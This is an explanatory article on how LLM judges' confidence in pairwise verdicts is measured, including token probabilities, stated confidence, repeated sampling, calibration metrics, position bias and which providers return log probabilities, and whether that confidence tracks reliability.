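# LLM judges' confidence in pairwise verdicts: how it is measured and whether it tracks reliability

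## What would it mean for a judge's confidence to be right?

An LLM judge is a large language model prompted or trained to evaluate other models' answers. Human raters are slow and expensive, so developers use LLM judges to rank chatbots, supply a reward signal in training and pick the best of several candidate answers. In pairwise judging, the judge reads a question with two answers and picks the better one. Its pairwise verdict is first, second or, if the instructions allow it, tie.

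Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) gave the practice its usual name in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* and published their prompt. It instructs the judge to compare two answers impartially on helpfulness, accuracy, depth and similar qualities, and to ignore their order and length. The question and the answers of "Assistant A" and "Assistant B" follow. The judge must write a short explanation and then one letter in double square brackets: A, B, or C for a tie. In one example, the question asks for the total cost of five novels at $20 each, three history books at $30 each and two philosophy books at $45 each. Assistant A answered $115 and Assistant B answered $295. GPT-4, acting as judge, said B was correct, wrote 100 + 90 + 90 = 295 in support, and chose B. The correct total is $280, which GPT-4 found when the researchers gave it the question alone.

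That reply doesn't show how sure the judge was. A confidence is a number between 0 and 1 attached to the verdict, taken either from the probability the model gave to the verdict letter or from a figure the model writes when asked. It is mainly used to decide which verdicts to act on. For instance, *SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) accepts only verdicts whose confidence passes a threshold and abstains on the rest. The threshold is chosen to keep the error rate among accepted verdicts below a level the user has set, such as 10%.

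### Agreement with a label, survival of a swap

People call a verdict reliable in two senses. It may agree with a reference label, which is a record, from human raters or a benchmark, of which answer is better. Or it may survive an order swap, meaning that the judge still prefers the same answer when the two answers trade places. If the preference changes, the result is a flip. If the label favours answer X over answer Y and the judge may not declare a tie, four outcomes are possible across the two orders.

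| Verdict with X shown first | Verdict with Y shown first | Agrees with the label? | Survives the swap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | X | In both orders | Yes |
| Y | Y | In neither order | Yes |
| X | Y | Only when X comes first | No |
| Y | X | Only when Y comes first | No |

Suppose answer X is better than answer Y, and a judge compares them twice, first with X shown first and then with Y shown first. If the judge picks Y both times, it is consistently wrong. If it picks X and then Y, it took whichever answer came first, and anyone who ran only the first order would have counted the verdict as correct.

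Simple arithmetic links the two senses. When a judge's verdict on a pair flips with the order, exactly one of the two verdicts matches the label, so their accuracies sum to one, as *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) notes. If a share *f* of pairs flip and a share *c* are right in both orders, the judge's accuracy averaged over the orders is *c* + *f*/2. A judge with 80% average accuracy and a 20% flip rate is therefore right both times on 70% of pairs and wrong both times on 10%. A 40% flip rate caps average accuracy at 80%, while a flip rate of zero is compatible with any average accuracy from 0% to 100%.

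Some researchers combine both senses in one score. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) uses "consistent accuracy" (the quantity *c*), which credits a judge only when it picks the better answer in both orders. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) uses nearly the same rule, but also counts a pair as correct when the judge picks the better answer in one order and declares a tie in the other. Under either rule, a judge that always chose the first answer would get no pairs right. One that guessed separately in each order, by tossing a coin, would get 25% right, not the 50% that *JudgeBench* gives as the score for random guessing.

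Running the same prompt again with the answers in the same order is a weaker test than swapping them, because a judge that always picked the first answer would repeat itself perfectly. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) evaluated 21 judges and found two, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, that had test-retest reliability above 0.95 but markedly favoured one position. The share of verdicts going to that position differed from one half by 0.192 for Qwen and 0.125 for Gemini. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) reports a similar mismatch for scores given to single answers. LLaMA-3-8B had an exact consistency of 97.3% over three runs, against 92.3% for Qwen2.5-7B, but its scores followed human ratings less closely. On mathematics, its correlation with human ratings was 0.026, against 0.506 for Qwen2.5-7B.

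Norman and colleagues' two judges show position bias, a tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. Researchers first demonstrated this bias in 2023, in models long since superseded. In a deliberately hard test, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write two similar answers to each opening question of MT-bench, their set of 80 questions, and showed each pair to three judges in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders in 65.0% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46.2% and Claude-v1 in 23.8%. Claude-v1 favoured the first answer in 75.0% of cases, partly because it favoured the name "Assistant A". Its consistency rose to 56.2% when the researchers renamed the assistants.

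Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*, compared answers from ChatGPT and Vicuna-13B, a smaller open model. With ChatGPT as judge, Vicuna won 2.5% of 80 comparisons when its answer came first and 82.5% when it came second. The two orders gave conflicting results on 66 questions. With GPT-4 as judge, they conflicted on 37, but on only 4 when Vicuna faced the weaker Alpaca-13B, which suggests that position matters mostly when the answers are close in quality. The favoured position also varied between studies. ChatGPT favoured the second answer here, under a prompt that asked for two scores before any explanation, whereas GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT, had favoured the first under the prompt of Zheng and colleagues. Position still affects newer models. Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMAdBench*, measured a mean swap error of 31% across eight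 frontier judges.

### What the label records

Reference labels come in two kinds, which *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls preference-labelled and benchmark-labelled. MT-bench is preference-labelled. Its labels are the votes of 58 people, mostly graduate students, on which answer they liked better.

JudgeBench is of the second kind. Tan and colleagues took exam questions, logic puzzles, competition mathematics and coding problems with checkable solutions, sampled several answers to each from GPT-4o, and kept the questions it had answered correctly at least once and incorrectly at least once. This gave them 350 pairs, each with one correct and one incorrect answer. Because the same model wrote both answers, their style reveals little about which is correct. Tan and colleagues deliberately avoided human votes because, they argue, crowd workers short of time may favour longer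 or more plausible-sounding answers on hard problems.

A judge's accuracy depends heavily on which labels it is scored against. In Norman and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o matched the human votes on MT-bench 83.2% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 84.9%, excluding pairs the humans called ties. On JudgeBench they scored 66.7% and 96.4%. A confidence of 0.85 could be about right for both judges on MT-bench, but much too high for GPT-4o and much too low for Gemini on JudgeBench.

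People also disagree with each other, which limits how closely a judge can match human votes. Two of the raters in Zheng and colleagues' study agreed 81% of the time when neither called a tie, and 63% when ties counted. Wang and colleagues had three annotators label the same 80 comparisons, and each matched the majority label 71.7% of the time on average. Even that figure is inflated, because each annotator's own vote helped form the majority.

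Carelessness explains only a small part of this. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined the individual votes behind two preference datasets and found that annotators diverged on about 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. In the samples of these pairs that they read, differences in length and detail played a part in 38% and 44% of cases, respectively, while errors in the answers played a part in 14% and 24%. Some requests were vague, and the two answers reflected different but legitimate interpretations.

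On a home-workout question in Cao and colleagues' data, nineteen LLM judges split 8 to 11 over which answer was better. All nineteen rated one answer more specific, and all eighteen that gave the same verdict on insight in both answer orders rated the other more insightful. The judges agreed on how the answers differed but weighted those differences differently. Seven human raters agreed on the overall winner 62.1% of the time across 23 cases, most of them chosen because models disagreed about them.

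When people disagree about a pair, there may be no single right verdict, and then it is unclear what confidence would be right. Say 60% of people prefer X. If the label is the vote of one person drawn at random, a confidence of 0.6 in X is exactly correct. If the label is the majority vote of a large panel, X wins practically every time and 0.6 is far too low. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, argue that raters should be able to mark every option they find reasonable, and that forcing one choice discards information. In their experiment on rating toxic comments, the usual validation method selected a judge that performed 34% worse than the one their own method selected. That task involved single texts, but the objection applies equally to pairs.

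### Calibration and discrimination

Once the label is settled, a set of confidences can be good in two separate ways. Calibration is how closely confidence matches observed accuracy. In the standard illustration, from *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017), 80 of 100 predictions made at 0.8 confidence should be right. Discrimination is the degree to which right verdicts receive higher confidence than wrong ones.

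The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. One sorts the *n* verdicts into *M* bins by confidence, for example ten bins of width 0.1. For each bin $B_m$ one takes the share of verdicts that are right, $\mathrm{acc}(B_m)$, and the average confidence, $\mathrm{conf}(B_m)$. ECE is the average gap between the two, with each bin weighted by the number of verdicts $|B_m|$ it holds:

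$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Zero is perfect. The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared distance between the confidence $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, where $y_i$ is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

The Brier score depends on both calibration and discrimination. Lower is better, and a judge that gave every verdict a confidence of 0.5 would score 0.25. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) points out that the Brier score has an advantage over ECE, because a model can push ECE towards zero by reporting its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer, whereas only the true probabilities minimise the Brier score.

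For discrimination the usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Draw one right verdict and one wrong verdict at random. AUROC is the probability that the right one has the higher confidence, with equal confidences counting as half:

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \Pr(p_{\text{right}} > p_{\text{wrong}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(p_{\text{right}} = p_{\text{wrong}})$$

An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. AUROC depends only on how the confidences are ranked, so adding the same amount to each one doesn't change it.

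Studies of LLM judges do not always report both calibration and discrimination. *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), for example, applies five measures to 14 models on JudgeBench, including ECE and the Brier score, but none of the five isolates discrimination.

Suppose a judge gives ten verdicts, all with confidence 0.95, and seven are right. All ten fall in one bin, where accuracy is 0.70 and confidence is 0.95, so ECE is 0.25. Every comparison between a right and a wrong verdict is a tie, so AUROC is 0.5. If confidence in only the three wrong verdicts drops to 0.90, the right verdict has the higher confidence in all 21 comparisons and AUROC rises to 1, but average confidence is still 0.935 while accuracy is 0.70. The last row of the table adds a judge that gives every verdict a confidence of 0.70.

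| Confidence on the ten verdicts | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 on all | 0.250 | 0.273 | 0.5 |
| 0.95 on the seven right, 0.90 on the three wrong | 0.305 | 0.245 | 1 |
| 0.70 on all | 0 | 0.210 | 0.5 |

The 0.305 in the middle row comes from using bins of width 0.1, with 0.90 at the top of one bin and 0.95 inside the next. The three wrong verdicts are then alone in a bin with a gap of 0.90. If one wider bin held all ten verdicts, ECE would be 0.235, and the change would look like a small improvement in calibration. With few verdicts, a difference of this size in ECE can come from the binning alone.

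The middle judge is the most useful of the three for someone who has to act on the verdicts, but its confidence is misleading at face value. A cutoff of 0.92 keeps the seven right verdicts and sends the three wrong ones elsewhere, though finding that cutoff requires some verdicts with known labels. A user who instead accepts everything at 0.90 or above, expecting at most one error in ten, accepts all ten verdicts and gets three errors. For the judge that gives 0.70 to everything, confidence matches overall accuracy but can't help a user tell which verdicts are wrong. Rescaling can't fix this, because verdicts with the same confidence will still have the same confidence afterwards.

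All three measures work for either sense of reliability. To test whether confidence predicts stability under an order swap, one sets $y_i$ to 1 if the judge prefers the same answer in both orders and to 0 if its preference flips. The same judge can score very differently on stability and on agreement with the labels. If it gives 0.95 confidence to each of a hundred verdicts, and 95 survive the swap but 60 match the label, its ECE is 0 for stability and 0.35 for agreement.

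## How is a judge's confidence computed?

A language model writes its reply one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each logit $z_i$ and dividing by the total:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose a judge is about to write its verdict. The logits are 2.0 for "A", 0.5 for "B" and -1.0 for "Tie", and every other token is so unlikely that we can ignore it. The exponentials are 7.389, 1.649 and 0.368, which add up to 9.406. Dividing by that total gives probabilities of 0.786, 0.175 and 0.039. The judge writes "A", so its verdict-token probability is 0.786. APIs usually return the natural logarithm of this number, here -0.241, which is called a log probability or "logprob".

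Xie, Li and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Analysis of Uncertainty in Large Language Model Evaluations*, call the verdict-token probability "evaluation confidence". In one example, the judge was given two answers to a question about a unique trait of the raccoon. It preferred the answer describing the animal's masked face to one claiming that it can open and close its eyes while they are closed, with an evaluation confidence of 88.69%. The paper also reports a "response confidence" for each answer, which is the average probability of all its tokens and so measures the confidence of the model that wrote the answer, not the judge's. The response confidences were 87.96% for the first answer and 68.89% for the second.

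### One output, several confidences

A user who doesn't need ties can drop "Tie" and renormalise, which means rescaling the other two probabilities so that they sum to one. In the example, this raises confidence in A from 0.786 to 7.389 / (7.389 + 1.649) = 0.818, even though the judge's output is the same. A third convention counts a tie as half a win for each side, which gives 0.805.

When a tie is likely, renormalising can change the verdict. If the probabilities are 0.30 for A, 0.10 for B and 0.60 for a tie, the judge declares a tie with confidence 0.60. Without the tie option, it prefers A with confidence 0.75. Some judges declare ties often enough for this to matter in practice. When Xie and colleagues had GPT-4o compare two Llama 2 models on MT-bench, it declared a tie in 53.5 of the 80 comparisons, averaged over the two orders, while Llama-3-70B declared a tie in only 3.

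The raw probability also depends on tokens that aren't verdicts, such as a line break or the first word of a sentence. If these tokens hold 10% of the probability, "A" has a raw probability of 0.707. Rescaling over the three labels brings it back to 0.786.

Some verdicts are longer than one token. Suppose a judge writes "Response 1". It gives "Response" a probability of 1.0, because all its verdicts start with that word, and then gives "1" a probability of 0.8. The first token alone gives a confidence of 1.0, the product of the two gives 0.8, and their geometric mean, which some researchers use so that longer answers don't score lower, gives 0.894. Only 0.8 reflects the choice between the two responses. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that even in multiple-choice tests, measured confidence depends on which tokens represent the answer and how the calculation adjusts for its length.

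Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, found the verdict token by looking for the format that the prompt asked for. If the judge didn't follow that format, they used the last position at which the possible verdicts together held more than half of the probability. If there was no such position, they recorded a tie, so a formatting failure looks like indecision. For the smaller models that they ran themselves and asked for only a verdict, they wrote the opening words of the reply and read the next token.

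One label can also correspond to several tokens. Many models have one token for "A" and another for "A" with a space before it. If these have probabilities of 0.45 and 0.33, a program that reads only the likelier token reports 0.45, and a program that adds them reports 0.78. Verdict scales with more options split the probability in a similar way. Wang, Zhang and Choi tried scales with two, three and five options, and the five-option scale separates "significantly better" from "slightly better". If a judge gives these two verdicts probabilities of 0.35 and 0.45 in favour of A, its verdict-token probability is 0.45, but its total probability that A is better is 0.80.

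Temperature is a number that divides every logit before the softmax. Values below 1 concentrate probability on the most likely token, and values above 1 spread it out. In the example, A has a probability of 0.884 at a temperature of 0.7 and 0.590 at 2. At zero the model always writes the most likely token, so a confidence computed at that temperature would be 1 for every verdict. Xie and colleagues generated their verdicts at temperature 0 but report an average confidence of 0.699 for GPT-4o on MT-bench, so those probabilities must come from a different temperature. Wang, Zhang and Choi report using a temperature of 1. With only two labels, confidence depends only on the gap between their logits, so changing the temperature alters calibration but not the ranking of verdicts or the AUROC. With three labels, the ranking can change too.

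| How one reads the same logits | Confidence in A |
|---|---|
| Three labels, temperature 1 | 0.786 |
| Tie dropped, the rest renormalised | 0.818 |
| Tie counted as half a win | 0.805 |
| Three labels, temperature 0.7 | 0.884 |
| Three labels, temperature 2 | 0.590 |
| Other tokens hold 10%, no renormalising | 0.707 |

When a judge writes an explanation before its verdict, the verdict's probability is conditional on that explanation, and no arithmetic can undo this effect. Xie and colleagues' default prompt asks for the verdict and then a short explanation, and an alternative prompt reverses the order. If a judge using the reversed order writes explanations favouring A half the time and B the other half, then follows each explanation with probability 0.99, every run shows a confidence of 0.99, although the judge picks A only about half the time. Wang, Zhang and Choi found that reasoning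 first narrowed the spread of probability across verdicts in every comparison they made with GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B.

### What papers leave unstated

Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, measured how much such choices matter. They studied question answering, not judging, but read token probabilities in the same way. Five open-weight models answered questions from four datasets and stated the probability that each answer was correct. Kim and Kang then kept each answer, its stated probability and its correctness label fixed, and read the answer's token probability after different prompts.

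The answers had an average token probability of 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced them, which also asked for a confidence. The AUROC of the token probabilities also rose, from 0.568 to 0.757. The model's stated confidences had an AUROC of 0.702, so they looked better than token probabilities with the bare question and worse with the original prompt. Most of the change came from the wording of the instruction. Moving the word "Answer:" from the end of the user's message to the start of the model's reply made little difference.

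A correction fitted under one prompt didn't transfer to the other either. Kim and Kang fitted a curve that maps token probability to observed accuracy under one prompt, then applied it to the probabilities from the other. In all 20 settings, the Brier score was worse than with a curve fitted to the prompt that produced the probabilities, by 0.05 to 0.15 on average depending on the method and direction. Editing a judge's prompt is therefore likely to require a new confidence threshold.

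Kim and Kang also checked what twelve earlier studies, covering 15 methods, reported about their measurements. All twelve compared stated confidence with a probability-based signal.

| What a reader needs to know | Methods with an explicit statement |
|---|---|
| Which text the researchers scored | 12 of 15 |
| The prompt, and where in it the answer starts | 11 of 15 |
| How they combined the probabilities of several tokens | 7 of the 9 that needed to |

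Kim and Kang give the last figure as 7 of 15, but six of the methods read a single token or counted samples, so they had nothing to combine. Seven of the 15 methods had linked code. Kim and Kang selected the studies by hand and warn that the counts don't show how common these omissions are in the field. For several of the omissions, a reader can roughly infer what the researchers did from the rest of their paper.

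### Matching probabilities to answers after a swap

Judging in both orders adds a bookkeeping step. The letters "A" and "B" name positions, so "A" means answer X when X comes first and answer Y when Y comes first. Before comparing the two runs, one has to convert the per-position probabilities into probabilities for the answers. If $p_1$ comes from the run with X first and $p_2$ from the run with Y first, the average probability for X is

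$$p(X) = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[\,p_1(\text{A}) + p_2(\text{B})\,\bigr]$$

Take the renormalised example, in which the judge gave "A" 0.818 with X first, and suppose it gives "A" 0.600 after the swap.

| Order | "A" | "B" | Answer X | Answer Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X first | 0.818 | 0.182 | 0.818 | 0.182 |
| Y first | 0.600 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.600 |
| Average | 0.709 | 0.291 | 0.609 | 0.391 |

The letter columns show that the judge chose "A" both times with fair confidence, and the answer columns show that its preferred answer changed. Averaging by letter gives "A" 0.709, which measures the judge's lean towards the first position, not which answer is better. Averaging by answer gives X 0.609. If a judge ignored the answers and always gave "A" 0.818, each answer would average exactly 0.5.

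On the five-option scale, "A is slightly better" in one order corresponds to "B is slightly better" in the other, and the same goes for "significantly better". A tie means the same thing in both orders, so it needs no conversion.

Wang, Zhang and Choi compare combining the two runs before and after reading off a verdict. Averaging the probabilities first gives a preference for X at 0.609. Taking a verdict from each run first gives one vote for each answer, and so a tie. This second approach discards the judge's greater confidence in X than in Y.

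### Asking the judge, or asking it repeatedly

A judge states its confidence only when prompted to. Hsiao (2026), in *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, asks judges whether a text meets a standard, such as whether a summary is relevant. The judge writes True or False and then a confidence from 0 to 100 in the same reply. A rubric explains the scale, where 95 to 100 means absolutely certain, 70 to 84 means good evidence with minor ambiguities, and 45 to 54 means mixed evidence. Hsiao's judges assess one text at a time, but the format would work just as well for pairs, with A or B in place of True or False.

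Scores on this scale can't be read directly as percentages. A judge choosing between two options should switch if it thinks its choice is less than 50% likely to be right. In the rubric, Hsiao suggests switching only below 25 and describes 25 to 34 as the range where the opposite answer "may be equally valid". A score of 30 therefore means something closer to a probability of 0.5. Ratings from 1 to 5 are even harder to convert to probabilities. A rating of 4 could stand for 0.8 (four fifths), 0.75 (three of the four steps from 0 to 1) or 0.875 (three of the four steps from 0.5 to 1). The choice of conversion affects ECE and the Brier score but not AUROC.

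Asking the judge for a probability avoids the conversion. Kim and Kang ask the model for its best guess and the probability, from 0.0 to 1.0, that the guess is correct. For a pair, one can instead ask for the probability that A beats B. A reply of 0.2 is then a verdict for B with a confidence of 0.8. If the judge is asked again with the order swapped, one subtracts the second reply from 1 before comparing it with the first. The judge doesn't always produce a readable number. In Kim and Kang's worst case, about 10% of replies were unusable, often because the answer reached the length limit before the model gave the probability.

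A model's stated confidence can also depend on factors other than correctness. Kim and Kang supplied models with an answer and had them output only the probability that it was right. On TriviaQA, a quiz dataset that accepts several forms of each answer, the stated probability averaged 0.114 higher for the dataset's standard form than for the first alternative on its list, although both were correct. A judge has a similar task, since it usually assesses text that another model wrote.

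The judge can also score both answers, and the gap between the scores serves as a measure of confidence. Wang, Zhang and Choi use scores from 1 to 9. The judge writes one score before the other, so the probabilities for the second score are conditional on the first. Getting the full joint distribution would require feeding each of the nine possible first scores back to the model and reading the probabilities for the second score each time. Wang, Zhang and Choi considered this too expensive for models behind a paid interface, so they used only the first score the judge actually wrote.

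Repeated sampling runs the same prompt several times at a temperature above zero and measures confidence as the share of runs that agree with the most common verdict. It needs neither token probabilities nor a stated confidence. Xie and colleagues tried 5, 10 and 20 runs at a temperature of 0.7, and report that this agreement and stated confidence showed the same broad patterns across judges as token probabilities did. If the judge reasons before its verdict, the reasoning can differ between runs. A judge whose explanations favour A and B equally often would have an agreement of about 0.5, even if its confidence after each explanation were 99%.

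The result is coarse, though, because agreement across five runs with two possible verdicts can only be 0.6, 0.8 or 1.0. If the judge picks A with a true probability of 0.8, the share of A verdicts has a standard error of 0.18 with five runs, 0.13 with ten and 0.09 with twenty. Temperature also affects the result. For a judge that gives its verdict immediately, with the logits from the example, the share of A verdicts at a temperature of 0.7 would converge to 0.884 rather than 0.786 as the number of runs grows.

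| Signal | Calls per pair, one order | Calls per pair, both orders | Needs token probabilities? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict-token probability | 1 | 2 | Yes |
| Rating or probability stated with the verdict | 1 | 2 | No |
| Rating or probability requested in a follow-up | 2 | 4 | No |
| Agreement among *k* samples | *k* | 2*k* | No |

Judging 1,000 pairs in both orders would take 20,000 calls if confidence is computed from ten sampled verdicts per prompt, but only 2,000 if it is read from a token probability or stated by the judge along with its verdict.

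### Which providers return token probabilities?

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can read all of its logits. The provider of a hosted model controls access to them, and that access has become rarer. The table combines Hsiao's survey of recent models with a later entry in OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026).

| Models | Token probabilities | Most alternatives listed per token |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 | Yes | 20 |
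| OpenAI o1, GPT-5 | No | |
| OpenAI GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 | Depends on settings | 5 |
| OpenAI GPT-6 Astra | No | |
| Google Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | 20 |
| Google Gemini 3.0 Pro, 3.1 Pro | No | |
| Anthropic Claude, all models | No | |

Hsiao writes in the main text that Google withdrew access to token probabilities with Gemini 3.1 Pro, but the detailed table in the supplement dates the change to 3.0 Pro, released in November 2025. Hsiao also describes GPT as the only leading family that still returns token probabilities, but OpenAI's newer flagships don't. GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, supports neither log probabilities nor a custom temperature. GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper model released later that month, probably doesn't return log probabilities either, because GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 return them only with reasoning switched off, and according to OpenAI's *Model guidance*, reasoning can't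 be switched off in GPT-6.1 Sol.

Even partial access can be unreliable. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a March 2026 thread on OpenAI's developer forum, users tested several models with reasoning off. GPT-5.1 returned up to five alternatives for each token. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 returned the probability of each output token, but gave a server error when a user requested two or more alternatives. Another user later successfully requested 20 alternatives from GPT-5.4, but GPT-5.4 mini still failed. Without the alternatives, someone using the example judge would see the 0.786 for "A" but not how the remaining 0.214 is split between "B" and "Tie", so they could not compute the renormalised 0.818.

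For a judge such as GPT-6 Astra, that leaves stated confidence and repeated sampling, and OpenAI's fixed settings determine how much the samples vary.

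## How much does confidence vary between judges and prompts?

Average confidence in pairwise verdicts ranges from about 0.6 to almost 1, depending on the judge and the prompt. Xie and colleagues give the most detailed figures, though all nine of their judges date from 2024 or earlier. Six are general-purpose models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-3.5-Turbo, Llama-2-70B, Llama-3-70B and Qwen2-72B. The other three, PandaLM-7B and two sizes of Prometheus 2, are open models trained specifically for judging.

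Each judge compared answers from two Meta chatbots, Llama-2-7B and the larger Llama-2-13B, to the 80 opening questions of MT-bench and the 170 instructions of the PandaLM test set. The judges saw every pair in both orders and could declare a tie. Xie and colleagues gave the general-purpose models their verdict-first and reasoning-first prompts, and a third that had the judge write its own answer before comparing the chatbots' answers. The specially trained judges used the format they were trained on, which was verdict first for PandaLM-7B and reasoning first for Prometheus 2. The table gives the average verdict-token probability on MT-bench.

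| Judge | Verdict first | Own answer first | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.699 | 0.799 | 0.940 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.776 | 0.793 | 0.990 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.848 | 0.802 | 0.924 |
| Llama-2-70B | 0.908 | 0.956 | 0.991 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.791 | 0.991 | 0.999 |
| Qwen2-72B | 0.762 | 0.944 | 0.988 |
| PandaLM-7B | 0.617 | | |
| Prometheus2-7B | | | 0.990 |
| Prometheus2-8x7B | | | 0.967 |

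The prompt affects confidence about as much as the choice of judge does. Putting the reasoning before the verdict raised the average confidence of the six general-purpose judges from 0.797 to 0.972. That rise of 0.175 is nearly as large as the 0.209 gap between GPT-4o and Llama-2-70B when both gave the verdict first. The change also moved GPT-3.5-Turbo from second most confident of the six to least confident, and Llama-3-70B from third to first. Having the judge write its own answer had less consistent effects. It raised confidence sharply for Llama-3-70B and Qwen2-72B but lowered it for GPT-3.5-Turbo, and on the PandaLM test set confidence fell for all three OpenAI models.

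The figure for PandaLM-7B is uncertain, because the paper gives 0.617 in its full results and 0.596 in a summary of the same experiment. The full results also list an average of 0.707 for the seven judges that gave the verdict first, but their plain mean is 0.772. Averaging PandaLM-7B with the mean of the other six gives 0.707, so PandaLM-7B seems to have received half the weight.

All six general-purpose judges were more confident on the PandaLM test set than on MT-bench. With the verdict first, their average confidence rose from 0.797 on MT-bench to 0.850 on PandaLM. GPT-4o's confidence rose the most, from 0.699 to 0.809, and Llama-2-70B's the least, from 0.908 to 0.931. Xie and colleagues describe MT-bench as common but difficult tasks and the PandaLM set as novel, unfamiliar ones, so unfamiliarity did not make these judges less confident. The mix of verdicts also differed, with GPT-4o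 mini declaring a tie on 12% of MT-bench pairs and 33% of PandaLM pairs.

The same judges were less confident when they scored one answer at a time from 0 to 9. Their confidence averaged 0.654 on MT-bench, and GPT-4o's was only 0.417. Xie and colleagues suggest that comparing two answers makes a judge more decisive. But much of the gap may arise simply because a judge choosing among ten scores can split its probability between a 6 and a 7, which mean nearly the same thing, while a pairwise judge has only three options.

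### Other ways of measuring, and newer judges

Xie and colleagues repeated the MT-bench comparison with stated confidence and with agreement among repeated runs.

| Judge | Token probability | 5 runs | 10 runs | 20 runs | Stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.699 | 0.751 | 0.725 | 0.696 | 0.764 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.776 | 0.771 | 0.736 | 0.735 | 0.725 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.848 | 0.828 | 0.790 | 0.804 | 0.755 |
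| Llama-2-70B | 0.908 | 0.911 | 0.915 | 0.891 | 0.856 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.791 | 0.846 | 0.833 | 0.778 | 0.808 |
| Qwen2-72B | 0.762 | 0.765 | 0.717 | 0.657 | 0.730 |
| Average | 0.797 | 0.812 | 0.786 | 0.760 | 0.773 |

Llama-2-70B scores highest in every column. The judges rank in almost the same order by agreement over 20 runs as by token probability (rank correlation 0.94), but stated confidence matches the token-probability ranking less closely (0.49). GPT-4o is the least confident judge by token probability but the third most confident by its own statements. Six judges are too few to estimate these correlations precisely, but the choice of method can clearly change which judge appears least confident.

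Average agreement falls as the number of runs grows, partly because chance inflates agreement in small samples. A judge that picked A or B by tossing a coin would average 0.69 agreement over five runs and 0.59 over twenty. Agreement figures are therefore comparable only when they come from the same number of runs.

Newer judges differ just as widely. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) reports a test in which judges compared answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash and the smaller Flash-Lite on 80 prompts, with ten runs per comparison. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the same verdict in all ten runs on 92.5% of prompts in each answer order. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the share was 82.3% in one order and 76.3% in the other.

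In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) collected confidences from 15 LLM judges on 1,850 pairs, with 1,500 from RewardBench, a set of labelled pairs on chat, safety and reasoning, and 350 from JudgeBench. Most of the judges stated a probability for each possible verdict without explaining their choice. JEV, a commercial judge that returns only a verdict and probabilities, gave confidences of 0.9 or above on 77% of RewardBench pairs but only 39% of JudgeBench pairs. The error rates in the paper imply that GPT-6 Astra was this confident on about 88% of RewardBench pairs and 86% of JudgeBench pairs. This steadiness was justified, since GPT-6 Astra was about equally accurate on both sets (92.5% and 93.1%), whereas JEV's accuracy fell from 92.5% on RewardBench to 78.6% on JudgeBench.

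### Reasoning before the verdict

Xie and colleagues interpret the higher confidence under the reasoning-first prompt as a benefit. They argue that step-by-step reasoning reduces ambiguity and so makes the judge less uncertain. They see support for this in the specially trained judges. Prometheus 2 reasons first and has an average confidence of at least 0.967, while PandaLM-7B gives its verdict first and is far less confident.

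But the two prompts produced different kinds of verdict. When GPT-4o reasoned first, its ties fell from 53.5 of 80 comparisons to 13.0 on MT-bench, and from 102 of 170 to 14.5 on the PandaLM test set. Its average confidence of 0.699 without reasoning is mostly for ties, while its average of 0.940 with reasoning is mostly for wins and losses. Xie and colleagues take the drop in ties as a sign of finer judgement. It could equally mean that writing an explanation leads a judge to pick a winner between two answers of about the same quality. They report no accuracy for these verdicts, so we can't tell from the experiment which explanation is right.

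With GPT-4o mini as the judge, even the winning chatbot depended on whether the verdict or the reasoning came first. The 13B model won by 43.5 to 27.0 when the verdict came first, but the 7B model won by 39.5 to 37.0 when the reasoning did. The judge's average confidence rose from 0.776 with the verdict first to 0.990 with the reasoning first.

Fewer ties can't fully explain the higher confidence. The paper reports that ties fell in every reasoning-first experiment, but Llama-3-70B's ties on MT-bench rose from 3.0 to 4.5, and its confidence still rose from 0.791 to 0.999.

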